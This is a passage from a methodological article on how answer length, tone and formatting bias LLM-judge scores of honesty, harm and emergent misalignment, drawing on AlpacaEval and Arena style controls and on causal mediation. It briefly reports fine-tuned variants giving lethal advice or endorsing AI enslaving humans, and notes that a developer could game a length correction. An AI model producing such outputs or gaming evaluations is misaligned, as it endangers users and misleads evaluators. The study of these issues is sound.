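This is encouraging for trait evaluations, but the 9% doesn't measure how far scores move. If one answer scores 80 and another 70, a wordier style could add five points to the second without changing their order. The tied scores are better evidence because they show that the score often doesn't change at all, but a seven-point scale hides small movements that a 100-point scale would show. "Does the answer contain three paragraphs?" is also much more precise than "How honest is it?", and a judge with a vague criterion needs other cues more.

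The list of features that judges notice in pairwise tests probably carries over to trait scores, as does the finding that judges react to them differently, sometimes even in opposite directions. The percentages do not carry over, so estimating the size of the effect requires absolute scores.

Recent results on absolute scores appear to conflict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with 0.59 more rubric points, and with about 1.2 more in six-turn conversations. The study compared answers to the same question scored by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote them. But it did not rewrite answers to change their length while holding content fixed, and a medical answer that is twice as long may well be more complete.

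*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how a correlation between length and score can mislead. Six configurations of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 24 open exam questions and then graded all the answers. Among answers to the same question, length and score correlated at 0.60 to 0.74. But the configurations that generally wrote more did not score higher, as they should have if the judges had been rewarding length itself. The more natural explanation is that some answers were longer because they contained more of what the question asked for.

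Most of the questions Lin's judges marked came with an official answer, which judges of traits don't have. Removing the detailed marking criteria made no measurable difference as long as the official answer stayed. When Lin removed that too, the judges agreed much less, with reliability falling from 0.89 to 0.63, and gave higher marks. The absence of length bias in Lin's tests is encouraging, but it may not extend to questions with no official answer, such as what a model would do as ruler of the world.

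Human raters aren't neutral about length either. In one set of essays in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), essay length correlated at 0.71 with human scores and less strongly with a language model's scores. In another set, the model was somewhat more sensitive to length than the human raters.

Even a small effect on absolute scores can matter when researchers compare variants, because averaging over hundreds of answers reduces random error but not the effect of a style that nearly all of them share. If fifty variants differ by only three or four points in honesty, a two-point style effect would account for much of the difference.

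### More sentences, more chances

The second route requires no mistake by the judge. Suppose that a rubric counts an answer as bad if at least one of its sentences is false or harmful, and let q be the chance that any given sentence is. One sentence is fine with probability 1 − q. If the sentences are independent, meaning that one bad sentence makes another neither more nor less likely, these probabilities multiply, and all n sentences are fine with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. It follows that

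chance of at least one bad sentence = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Chance that a sentence is bad | 5 sentences | 20 sentences | 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 63.6% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 99.5% |

At q = 2%, a variant looks more than three times as bad when its answers grow from 5 sentences to 20, even though each sentence is as reliable as before. The rate of bad answers rises almost in proportion to length when q is very small, but length makes less difference when q is large because nearly every answer is bad at any length.

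The independence assumption is quite wrong for some traits but reasonable for others, such as factual errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short biographies, split them into single facts and checked each against Wikipedia and, where necessary, a web search. An error in one fact made an error in the next only slightly more likely (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no measurable effect on the facts after that. When they falsified the opening sentence, the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before.

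Harmful sentences, by contrast, tend to cluster. An answer that helps with a fraud is likely to be harmful throughout. Suppose that 10% of a variant's answers are malicious and each sentence in them has a 20% chance of being harmful, while the other 90% of answers contain no harm. The average q is still 2%, but the chance of at least one harmful sentence is now 6.7% for 5 sentences and 9.9% for 20, and it can't exceed 10% at any length. If every answer were either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, the chance would be q at any length. Clustering always weakens the effect of length, so the formula probably overstates that effect for emergent misalignment, where whole answers often seem malicious.

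The formula also assumes that q stays the same as answers get longer, but for facts it rises. When Zhao and colleagues asked a model for biographies, 94.5% of the facts were correct at a requested length of 100 words and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, the figure fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The best explanation seems to be that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then runs out. Answers of 400 words were two to three percentage points more accurate when split between two parts of a person's life than when they covered only one. These results all come from a single model, but the mechanism is plausible.

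The same biographies show why an at-least-one rule can become useless. About 60 facts followed the opening sentence, and roughly 91% of them were correct. If errors were independent, fewer than one biography in a hundred would be error-free, so a judge that applied the rule strictly would call nearly all the biographies dishonest.

Few trait rubrics spell out such a rule, but a judge that scores an answer from 0 to 100 may still treat one shocking sentence as decisive. Judges also make errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, an answer of 20 harmless sentences has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, by the same formula. A judge could also overlook a bad sentence in a long answer. The relationship between length and judges' accuracy doesn't seem to follow a general rule. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted answers by length and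 found that it depends on the dataset.

Longer answers also have more room for useful sentences, such as warnings. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a response earns a share of the available points, but a single safety-critical error reduces its score to zero. When the researchers varied how verbose the models were, average scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters, where 1 is full marks. Longer responses therefore gained more points than they lost through additional errors, although the graders may also have favored length itself.

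Length can therefore move two trait scores in opposite directions. A variant with longer answers might score better on caution, because it now includes warnings, and worse on honesty, because it now makes more false claims. The two slopes in the earlier covariance formula would then have opposite signs, and two unrelated traits would appear negatively correlated. The two routes can also offset each other within a single trait. If a judge favors full answers, that might raise an honesty score by about as much as the extra false sentences lower it, so an honesty score that doesn't correlate with length may still contain both effects.

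### Counting claims instead of answers

An obvious remedy is to score claims rather than whole answers. A checker, usually another language model, splits an answer into separate claims and looks for evidence for each. If S claims have support and N do not, then

precision = S ÷ (S + N).

If 98% of a variant's claims are true, its expected precision is 98% whether it makes 5 claims or 50. Precision therefore avoids the problem that longer answers are more likely to contain at least one false claim. But as *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out, a model that states a single safe fact gets a perfect score. A variant that has become terse could seem more honest only because it keeps to the claims it is most likely to get right.

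The usual answer is to add recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. For an open question, though, nobody can list every fact that an ideal answer would contain. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues proposed choosing a number K instead, the number of supported claims a user would want. As *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets out, recall then rises with each supported claim until there are K of them, and further claims add nothing:

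recall@K = the smaller of S ÷ K and 1.

F1@K combines the two as a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K ÷ (precision + recall@K).

It is zero if the answer has no supported claims. The following made-up answers show how much depends on K:

| Claims in the answer | Precision | F1@5 | F1@20 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 supported, 0 unsupported | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
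| 18 supported, 2 unsupported | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 45 supported, 15 unsupported | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.56 |

The short answer scores highest at K = 5, the middle one at K = 20 and the long one at K = 100, even though a quarter of the long answer's claims lack support. Length therefore still influences F1@K, and researchers who choose K are deciding how long a good answer should be. *FactAlign* (2024) uses K = 100, which is defensible because its prompts ask for as many details as possible, but the same K would be unreasonable for the question about the deposit.

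Sometimes K need not be arbitrary. *Precise Information Control* studies tasks where the model must include every claim from a given text, so K is the number of claims in that text. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces K with a reference list of facts from documents retrieved for the question, and measures how many of those facts the answer covers.

These measures suit honesty better than harmfulness. If an answer contains one dangerous recommendation and 30 harmless sentences, about 3% of it is harmful. Another 30 harmless sentences would halve that figure, but a user who followed the recommendation would be no safer. Padding therefore lowers a variant's per-sentence rate, while under an at-least-one rule, writing more makes an answer more likely to count as harmful. Recall doesn't help, because a good answer has no target number of harmful claims. It is safer to report both rates along with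 the average answer length, so that readers can see whether a larger share of a variant's sentences are harmful or it is just writing more of them.

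## When is style a confound, and when is it part of the trait?

Whether style is a confound depends on the question being asked as well as on the trait. A variant may give users more harmful sentences only because it writes more sentences. A company about to release the variant should count them all, because users still receive them. A researcher who wants to know whether training made the model malicious may prefer to set aside the increase that comes from length.

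Fine-tuning changes both the content and the style of a variant's answers, and both affect the judge's score. Style also affects content, since a longer answer has room for more claims.

### One variant or many

Suppose a variant scores eight points lower on honesty than the original model. Some of the drop may have come through style, because training shortened the answers and the judge gave shorter answers lower scores. Style is then a mediator, a variable that carries part of an effect from cause to outcome, and not a confounder in the strict sense. *A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) reserves "confounding" for bias from a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, and answer length did not cause the training.

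Suppose a researcher has fifty variants of a model and wants to know why their honesty and caution scores correlate. Response length is a confounder here because it influences both scores.

Length can distort the average scores and the correlation between two traits independently. Suppose each extra word adds 0.05 points to both trait scores. If all fifty variants write 100 fewer words than the original model, each loses five points on both traits, but length adds nothing to the correlation because it changed equally for every variant. If half of the variants write 100 more words and the other half 100 fewer, the average shift due to length is zero. But both scores are five points too high in one half and five points too low in the other, so they will tend to correlate even if the traits are unrelated.

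The two problems need different corrections. To correct one variant's shift, researchers must estimate what the variant and the original model would score if they wrote in the same style. To correct the correlation, they must remove the part of each score that varies with style across the variants, for example with a partial correlation. Adding five points back to every score would fix the shift in the first example, but adding a constant never changes a correlation.

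Correcting for length can also remove some of the real correlation, because length may partly reflect how much training changed a variant. Variants trained for longer may drift further in both style and traits.

### Total and direct effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) illustrates mediation with a contraceptive pill that may cause blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of clots. The pill's total effect on clotting includes both influences, while its direct effect excludes the one that works through pregnancy.

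For language models, write S(v, m) for the average score that model v would get if it wrote in style m. Let v be 1 for the variant and 0 for the original model, and let m₁ and m₀ be their own usual styles. Then

total effect = S(1, m₁) − S(0, m₀)

controlled direct effect at style m = S(1, m) − S(0, m).

The total effect compares the two models as they are, while the controlled direct effect compares them as they would be if both wrote in one fixed style. The controlled direct effect can differ greatly depending on which style is fixed. In a hypothetical honesty evaluation, both models' short answers give only the fact they are most likely to get right. In long answers, the original model admits what it doesn't know, while the variant adds guesses.

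| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 86 |
| Variant | 88 | 61 |
| Controlled direct effect | −2 | −25 |

If the original model usually writes long answers and the variant usually writes short ones, the total effect is 88 − 86 = +2. The variant looks slightly more honest, even though it is less honest than the original at both lengths.

The two direct effects are equally correct. A developer whose product limits answers to two sentences needs the −2, and one whose product writes reports needs the −25. For a product that does both, *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes a standardized direct effect, in which the mediator (here, style) follows a chosen distribution instead of staying at one value. With equal numbers of short and long answers, it would be −13.5. The direct effect is the same in every style only if changing the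 style moves both models' scores by the same amount, which researchers can check by scoring both models in two or three styles.

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate direct effects from effects that pass through an intermediate variable. They proposed what they called the pure direct effect, which Pearl later renamed the natural direct effect. It holds the mediator at the level it would have had without the treatment. Here, that means scoring the variant in the original model's usual style:

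natural direct effect = S(1, m₀) − S(0, m₀) = 61 − 86 = −25.

The other part of the total effect, S(1, m₁) − S(1, m₀) = 88 − 61 = +27, comes through style, and the two parts add up to +2. This split measures how much of a shift style accounts for.

In medicine, the natural direct effect is very hard to measure. Pearl explains that researchers would have to observe the same patients both with and without the treatment, and Robins and Greenland showed that randomly assigning the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects. The effect is much easier to study in language models, because a researcher can ask both models the same question and try to get the variant to match the length of the original's answer.

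*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) points out that a controlled direct effect is meaningful only if there is a well-defined way to set the mediator, which here is response length. A researcher could shorten 300-word answers to 50 words by telling the model to be brief, cutting the answers off after 50 words, or having another model condense them. The instruction may lead the model to choose different claims, the cut removes whatever came last, and condensing keeps the gist but drops details. These three interventions could therefore produce three different scores for 50-word answers.

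### Comparing answers of equal length

Comparing only answers that happen to be equally long, or adding length to a regression, requires no intervention but can bias the estimate of the training's effect. Length is a consequence of the training, and adjusting for a consequence of a treatment can introduce what statisticians call post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals and found that 35 made this kind of adjustment.

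Suppose a model knows a lot about 50 of 100 test questions and little about the other 50. It answers the familiar questions briefly and rambles on the unfamiliar ones. Its average honesty score is 90 on the familiar questions and 60 on the unfamiliar ones, and length itself doesn't affect the judge's scores. Fine-tuning then makes all the model's answers brief but changes nothing else. The overall average is 75 before and after, so training had no effect on honesty.

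A researcher who compares only the short answers will find a large drop, from an average of 90 for the original model to 75 for the variant. The original model's short answers are all on familiar questions, while the variant's include the unfamiliar ones. The adjustment created the entire 15-point drop, because a hidden cause, the model's knowledge, affects both the length of an answer and its content.

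Comparing the two models question by question would solve this problem, but it would not help if the hidden cause differs between answers to the same question, as it may when the model samples its words at random. For example, an answer that happens to begin with contempt may stay contemptuous and end up both short and harmful.

Adjustment can also hide a real effect. If training makes a model contemptuous, and contempt makes its answers both curt and harmful, then curtness is a symptom of the change the researcher is looking for. Comparing answers of equal length would hide part of that change. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) covers this case in its definition of overadjustment, which includes controlling for a proxy downstream of an intermediate variable. Montgomery and colleagues warn that post-treatment bias can be of any size and in any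 direction.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) treats length as an "undesirable mediator" of a chat assistant's leaderboard results and uses a regression to estimate something close to a controlled direct effect. A developer could exploit this correction by cutting off the assistant's poor answers. Shortness and poor content would then coincide perfectly, and the regression would attribute the poor results to length. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues restrained the length term so that the regression attributes poor results to the assistant first.

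Discarding answers after training carries the same risk. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives the example of excluding participants who fail an attention check. If the treatment affects attention, and something unmeasured affects both attention and the outcome, the groups are no longer comparable after the exclusions. Coherence cutoffs in misalignment studies work much like attention checks. Dropping a variant's incoherent answers makes it look better aligned than it is if those answers tend to be its most hostile ones, and worse if they are mostly harmless. The cutoffs are reasonable because a misalignment score for gibberish means little, but studies should at least report how many answers they dropped from each variant.

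Some such adjustments are reasonable. Rosenbaum (1984) wrote in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable That Has Been Affected by the Treatment* that estimates from observational studies, where researchers do not assign the treatment, can be biased with or without the adjustment. He thought adjusting might be advisable when the groups differ substantially in a variable that the treatment should not have changed much, but he still recommended checking how far the conclusions depend on assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable. His advice could apply to a comparison of variants downloaded from different developers, if one developer's variants all write at great length for reasons unrelated to the trait.

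### When style belongs to the trait

Some traits consist partly of style. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a similar issue about discrimination. Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap vanished within departments. The overall gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments. The usual causal diagram treats choice of department as a mediator between sex and admission, which assumes that the link between sex and department could change without changing what sex is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are constituents of it, meaning that they help make up what sex is as a social status.

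Their claim about sex is controversial, but the distinction is easy to apply to courtesy. Kind wording is a large part of what courtesy is, not a cause of it, whereas a long answer might cause a judge to be generous. If a researcher rewrote all answers in one neutral tone before scoring them for courtesy, the differences would largely vanish because the rewriting would have removed the trait, not a source of error.

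A feature of style is part of the trait if a careful judge should give different scores to two answers that have the same content and differ only in that feature. Whether the scores should differ depends on how the trait is defined and can't be determined from correlations. For example, an honest answer might be defined as one that neither asserts what the model has reason to think false nor otherwise misleads, and a harmful answer as one that hurts the people who read it or act on it.

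Misalignment is harder to define. OpenAI, for example, leaves the definition to the judge's rubric, and a common rubric scores only how well an answer fits human values. Typical examples, however, concern content. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* lists encouraging users to harm themselves, stating that AI should enslave humans, and extreme sexism.

On these definitions, style should affect the three scores as follows:

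| Answer | Honesty | Harmfulness | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice in a threatening tone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless advice with profanity | No | Rarely | No |
| Dangerous advice, courteously put | Only through overconfidence | Only if it reassures | No |
| Long answer that buries a key fact | Yes, if it misleads | Yes | Only if it seems deliberate |

If the answer about the deposit ended, "Send him the photos, and don't make me tell you twice," the advice would still be good and nothing in it would be false, so the honesty score should not change. But a threatening tone is partly content, because a threat expresses a willingness to do something bad and can frighten the reader, which is a harm in itself. A rewrite in neutral prose would preserve what the answer said only if it stated the threat plainly instead of deleting it. Mere rudeness is different, because a curt answer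 need not threaten anyone.

Profane advice can be harmless. "Send him the damn photos" recommends exactly what the polite version does. Some listeners would mind the swearing, and an operator may have good reasons to forbid it, but people don't usually consider profanity alone to be misalignment. Judges do not reliably separate the two. According to *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, models that served as judges remained biased against profane answers even when explicitly told to evaluate only the content.

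In a real example from *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a user asked whether it was safe to put a metal rod into only one hole of an electrical outlet. A small model fine-tuned on customer-support conversations answered "Unquestionably!", explained why no current could flow, and offered further help. The advice could kill someone, and its friendly tone shouldn't lower its harm score. If anything, the reassurance makes the answer more harmful, because the user had said he was a bit afraid. "Unquestionably" also expresses certainty, which matters when scoring honesty if the model had reason for doubt. The researchers attributed the answer to the model's lack of knowledge and would not count it as emergent misalignment, even though it is extremely harmful.

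Another user in the same study, who had never dived, planned to try a friend's scuba equipment in the ocean. A variant trained on fiction replied with roughly a thousand words of jokes and rambling equipment checks. The warning not to hold one's breath while surfacing, which can rupture a diver's lungs, appeared near the end, so a user who stopped reading halfway would have missed it. The answer has other faults, including false reassurance, but the placement of the warning would be dangerous even if every sentence were true. Length and order are therefore part of the harm, and a condensed version that opened with the warning would be safer.

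The researchers classify that reply, and database queries given as answers to ordinary questions, as style spilling over from the training data. They gave the judge a description of each training dataset and told it to count only answers that suggested a change of personality. This filtered out most of the spillover and lowered the misalignment rates. The method is sensible for measuring emergent misalignment but would be poor for measuring harmfulness, because bad diving advice is just as dangerous when it is written like fiction.

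### Is a hostile tone evidence of a hostile disposition?

Some researchers would count tone as part of misalignment. If training changes which character the assistant imitates, as Marks and colleagues propose, then tone and advice both come from that character. Tone might reveal a bad disposition before any harmful advice appears, because any answer can be contemptuous but most questions offer little opportunity to do harm. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* offers some support for this link, reporting that training on harmless but scatological answers led to rare harmful ones, such as encouraging a user to mix household cleaning products.

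The argument for counting only content is that an evaluation should detect harm, and bad advice and harmful actions hurt people much more than bad manners do. A malicious model could also be polite. Tone is easy to change, as Han showed with a few hundred examples, so a new tone may reflect only the style of the training data.

A hostile tone is stronger evidence that a variant is malicious when fewer harmless variants share it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 variants are malicious, and that 60% of the malicious ones and 20% of the harmless ones sound hostile. Then 60 malicious and 180 harmless variants sound hostile, so a hostile-sounding variant has a 25% chance of being malicious, compared with 10% for variants in general. This is useful as a warning, but three out of four such warnings would be false. If the training examples were rude, 60% of the harmless variants might sound hostile too,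 and the chance that a hostile-sounding variant is malicious would then be 10%, the same as for any other variant.

Both sides can therefore be right about the facts, because tone can be evidence of a disposition without being part of it. The best way to use that evidence is to score tone separately and leave it out of the misalignment score, unless the tone itself does harm, as a threat does. If judges mark answers as misaligned for being rude, rudeness and misalignment will correlate even if rude variants give no worse advice, so the correlation can't show whether they do.

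## How does length-controlled scoring work?

Length-controlled scoring estimates the score an answer would get at a reference length. Evaluators fit a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts partly from length, then use it to estimate the verdicts at equal lengths. The method comes from leaderboards of chat assistants, where longer answers tended to win. Length is the easiest part of style to correct for because a program can count words without a judge.

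### Setting the length difference to zero

AlpacaEval, the leaderboard that Dubois and colleagues corrected, gives each model 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the baseline answers and is also the judge. For each instruction, it estimates the probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Dubois and colleagues predict the verdicts with a logistic regression that has a model term, a length term and an instruction term:

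P(model beats baseline on instruction x) = σ( θ + φ × tanh(d ÷ s) + ψ × γₓ ).

Here θ is how much better the model is than the baseline in general, on a log-odds scale. d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. γₓ is how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ, which varies by model, sets how much that difficulty matters.

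Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. Suppose a model wins 30% of the time with answers one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's, and the length coefficient φ is 0.8. Ignoring the instruction term, the total inside σ must be −0.85, because σ(−0.85) = 0.30. Length contributes 0.8 × tanh(−1) = −0.61. That leaves −0.24 for the model, so its length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.24), or 44%.

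A good correction should make it harder to gain points just by writing more. Dubois and colleagues therefore told several models either to answer in as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. These are the win rates for four of them, in percent, with the points that each model gains by switching from concise to verbose answers:

| Model | Raw: concise | Raw: verbose | Raw: gain | Controlled: concise | Controlled: verbose | Controlled: gain |
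|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 | 22.0 | 6.2 |

The correction works almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 can still gain 12 points by switching from concise to verbose answers, compared with 15 before. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference grows slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2 points. Dubois and colleagues report a large improvement overall because they divide the spread of each model's win rates under the concise, standard and verbose prompts by the model's average win rate, which the correction raises for most models. The remaining differences are not necessarily errors, since a concise answer may really be worse.

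The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The voters saw the answers at full length and may like long answers themselves, so the closer agreement, if real, suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had favored length more than people do. It does not show that the corrected score is free of length effects. Trait evaluations rarely have a large human ranking to check a correction against.

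### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Users of Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The research group LMSYS started it, and the company that now runs it has been called LMArena and, more recently, Arena. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts that A beats B with probability σ(β_A − β_B). LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four style features to this formula:

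P(A beats B) = σ( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ ).

The features z compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of lists, headers and bold elements. Each is a relative difference, (A − B) ÷ (A + B), which LMSYS then rescales so that the coefficients are comparable. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the relative difference is 0.33, than between answers of 500 and 520, where it is 0.02. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients γ together:

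| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A one-unit advantage in length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28, which raises an even chance of winning to 56%. Controlling for all four features moved Grok-2-mini down from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

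The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is added to the regression, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. A coefficient can thus include the effects of any related feature that the regression leaves out, whether of style or content. For example, LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation may make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The length coefficient would then include some of that improvement. LMSYS therefore calls its analysis observational and says it would like to run randomized trials.

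In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and tone as controls. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each answer's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative one. With these controls, Grok-3 fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena suggests is probably because some users had asked the models to insult them.

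The tone labels also reflect content. In LMArena's example of a very negative answer, the model was asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. It replied that this never happened and called the question nonsense. A good answer in an honesty evaluation should contradict the user here, so controlling for tone could remove part of the trait.

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), from the training-data company Scale AI, describes a leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from 2nd place to 7th. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but it doesn't rule out hidden causes. If extra thinking made some answers better, the control would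 have removed some real quality along with the bias.

As of 2026, Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard returned to the plain Bradley–Terry model as its default in August 2025 because style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. Researchers who score traits should therefore estimate the effect of length separately for each trait, judge and set of questions.

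In May 2026, Arena added two more features to the regression for comparisons that begin in the middle of a conversation. One corrects for voters' preference for the answer on the left. The other corrects for the advantage held by models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Correcting for position is much safer than correcting for length, because length is often related to quality, while position is not if the answers are placed at random.

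### From comparisons to trait scores

In a trait evaluation, the judge usually gives each answer a number instead of comparing it with a baseline. The same idea carries over with a slightly different regression:

score = a_v + q_x + b × log₂(length ÷ L) + noise.

a_v is the level of variant v, and q_x is how much higher or lower answers to question x tend to score than answers to the average question. L is the reference length, and b is the number of points an answer gains when its length doubles. The logarithm serves roughly the same purpose as tanh in AlpacaEval, since 50 more words should matter more to a 50-word answer than to a 1,000-word one.

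At the reference length, the logarithm is zero, so a_v is the variant's length-controlled score. If every variant answers the same questions equally often, it is

a_v = average score − b × (average log₂ length − log₂ L).

Suppose the original model averages 80 points for honesty with answers of about 400 words, a variant averages 72 with answers of about 100 words, and b is 3 points per doubling of length. At a reference length of 200 words, the original model loses 3 points and gets 77, while the variant gains 3 and gets 75. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 2. The other 6 points came from the difference in length, which is two doublings.

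The choice of L doesn't affect the gap as long as every variant has the same slope b. If the slopes differ, the gap depends on the reference length, like the controlled direct effects in the earlier honesty example. Researchers can test whether the slopes differ by letting b vary between variants. If they do, researchers should report the gap at two or three lengths that the variants produce.

For a misalignment rate, each answer either counts as misaligned or does not, so a logistic regression fits better:

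log-odds of misalignment = a_v + q_x + b × ln(length ÷ L).

Here b is also weak evidence of how length affects the rate. It should be close to 1 if harmful sentences are rare and independent of each other, and close to 0 if each answer is either malicious throughout or harmless throughout. However, a judge's preference for long or short answers would also shift b.

Answers to the same question are much more alike than answers to different questions. A standard program that treats all the answers as independent will therefore make the results of both regressions look too precise. Resampling whole questions, with all their answers, avoids this.

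### Slopes within and between variants

Because each variant has its own term a_v, the slope b comes entirely from comparing a variant's longer answers with its own shorter ones. The correction then applies this slope to the differences between variants, which may have quite different causes. In this made-up example, each variant writes equal numbers of shorter and longer answers:

| | Shorter answers | Longer answers | Average score |
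|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 100 words, 70 points | 200 words, 74 points | 72 |
| Variant B | 200 words, 70 points | 400 words, 74 points | 72 |

Within each variant, doubling the length of a response adds 4 points to its score. B's responses are twice as long as A's, but the two variants have the same average score. At a reference length of 200 words, the length-controlled scores are 74 for A and 70 for B.

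This correction is right if the judge adds 4 points for every doubling in length regardless of content, because B's answers then deserve lower scores than they received. But longer answers within a variant may score higher because some questions call for more, or because some answers cover more of what matters. If so, and B uses twice as many words as A to say the same things, the correction creates a 4-point gap that doesn't reflect a difference in honesty. Adding terms for the questions removes differences between questions, but not differences in how much each answer covers.

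Lin's exam answers, described earlier, fit this explanation, so subtracting the slope within questions would have unfairly lowered the scores of the configurations that wrote more.

The slope between variants can also be steeper than the slope within variants, for example if variants with more training have drifted further in both length and honesty. Leaving the terms a_v out of the regression doesn't help, because b then mixes the two slopes.

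A researcher wants to know how much the judge's score changes when an answer's length changes but its content does not. Neither slope measures this directly. The researcher would get a better estimate of b by rewording a few hundred answers at different lengths and scoring them again, and could then use that estimate for all the variants.

### Removing length from a correlation

Suppose that researchers score fifty variants for honesty and caution, and that the two scores correlate at 0.60. Each score also correlates at 0.70 with log length, averaged over the variant's answers. The partial correlation estimates how strongly the scores would correlate among variants with equally long answers. To calculate it, the researchers predict each score from log length, subtract the predictions from the actual scores, and correlate what is left. With H for honesty, C for caution and L for log length,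 this is the same as

partial correlation = (r_HC − r_HL × r_CL) ÷ √[(1 − r_HL²)(1 − r_CL²)]

= (0.60 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.22.

If the two scores were related only through length, they would correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. That leaves 0.11 of the observed correlation, which the formula divides by 0.51, the share of each score's variance that length does not predict, to give about 0.22. With fifty variants, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.07 to 0.47, so the remaining correlation could be substantial or absent.

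A low partial correlation doesn't show that most of the co-movement was an artefact of length, because the same three correlations can arise even if length has no effect on the judge. For example, training might change one underlying disposition by a different amount in each variant. This disposition might correlate at 0.775 with both trait scores and at 0.90 with length, perhaps because a more careful assistant explains more. The two trait scores would then correlate at 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.60, and each would correlate with length at 0.775 × 0.90 = 0.70. All of the co-movement would be real, but controlling for length would still reduce the correlation between the trait scores from 0.60 to 0.22, which is far too large a correction.

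The same numbers could also come from a polished style that the judge likes, a blend of warm tone, neat formatting and length, rather than from the disposition. In that case, none of the co-movement comes from the traits, and the correct figure is zero. The partial correlation of 0.22 is then too high, because controlling for length adjusts for only one part of the style. The correct figure could therefore be 0.60, zero or something in between, and the three correlations alone aren't enough to determine it.

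Adding more style features to the regression lowers the risk of correcting too little but raises the risk of correcting too much, especially with features such as tone that may be part of the trait.

An independent estimate of the judge's length bias would help much more. Suppose a rewording test shows that, with content held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in log length raises each trait score by only 0.3 standard deviations. Subtracting only this effect from both scores leaves a correlation of 0.40 between them. This is well above the partial correlation of 0.22, which assumes that length causes all of its correlation with each score.

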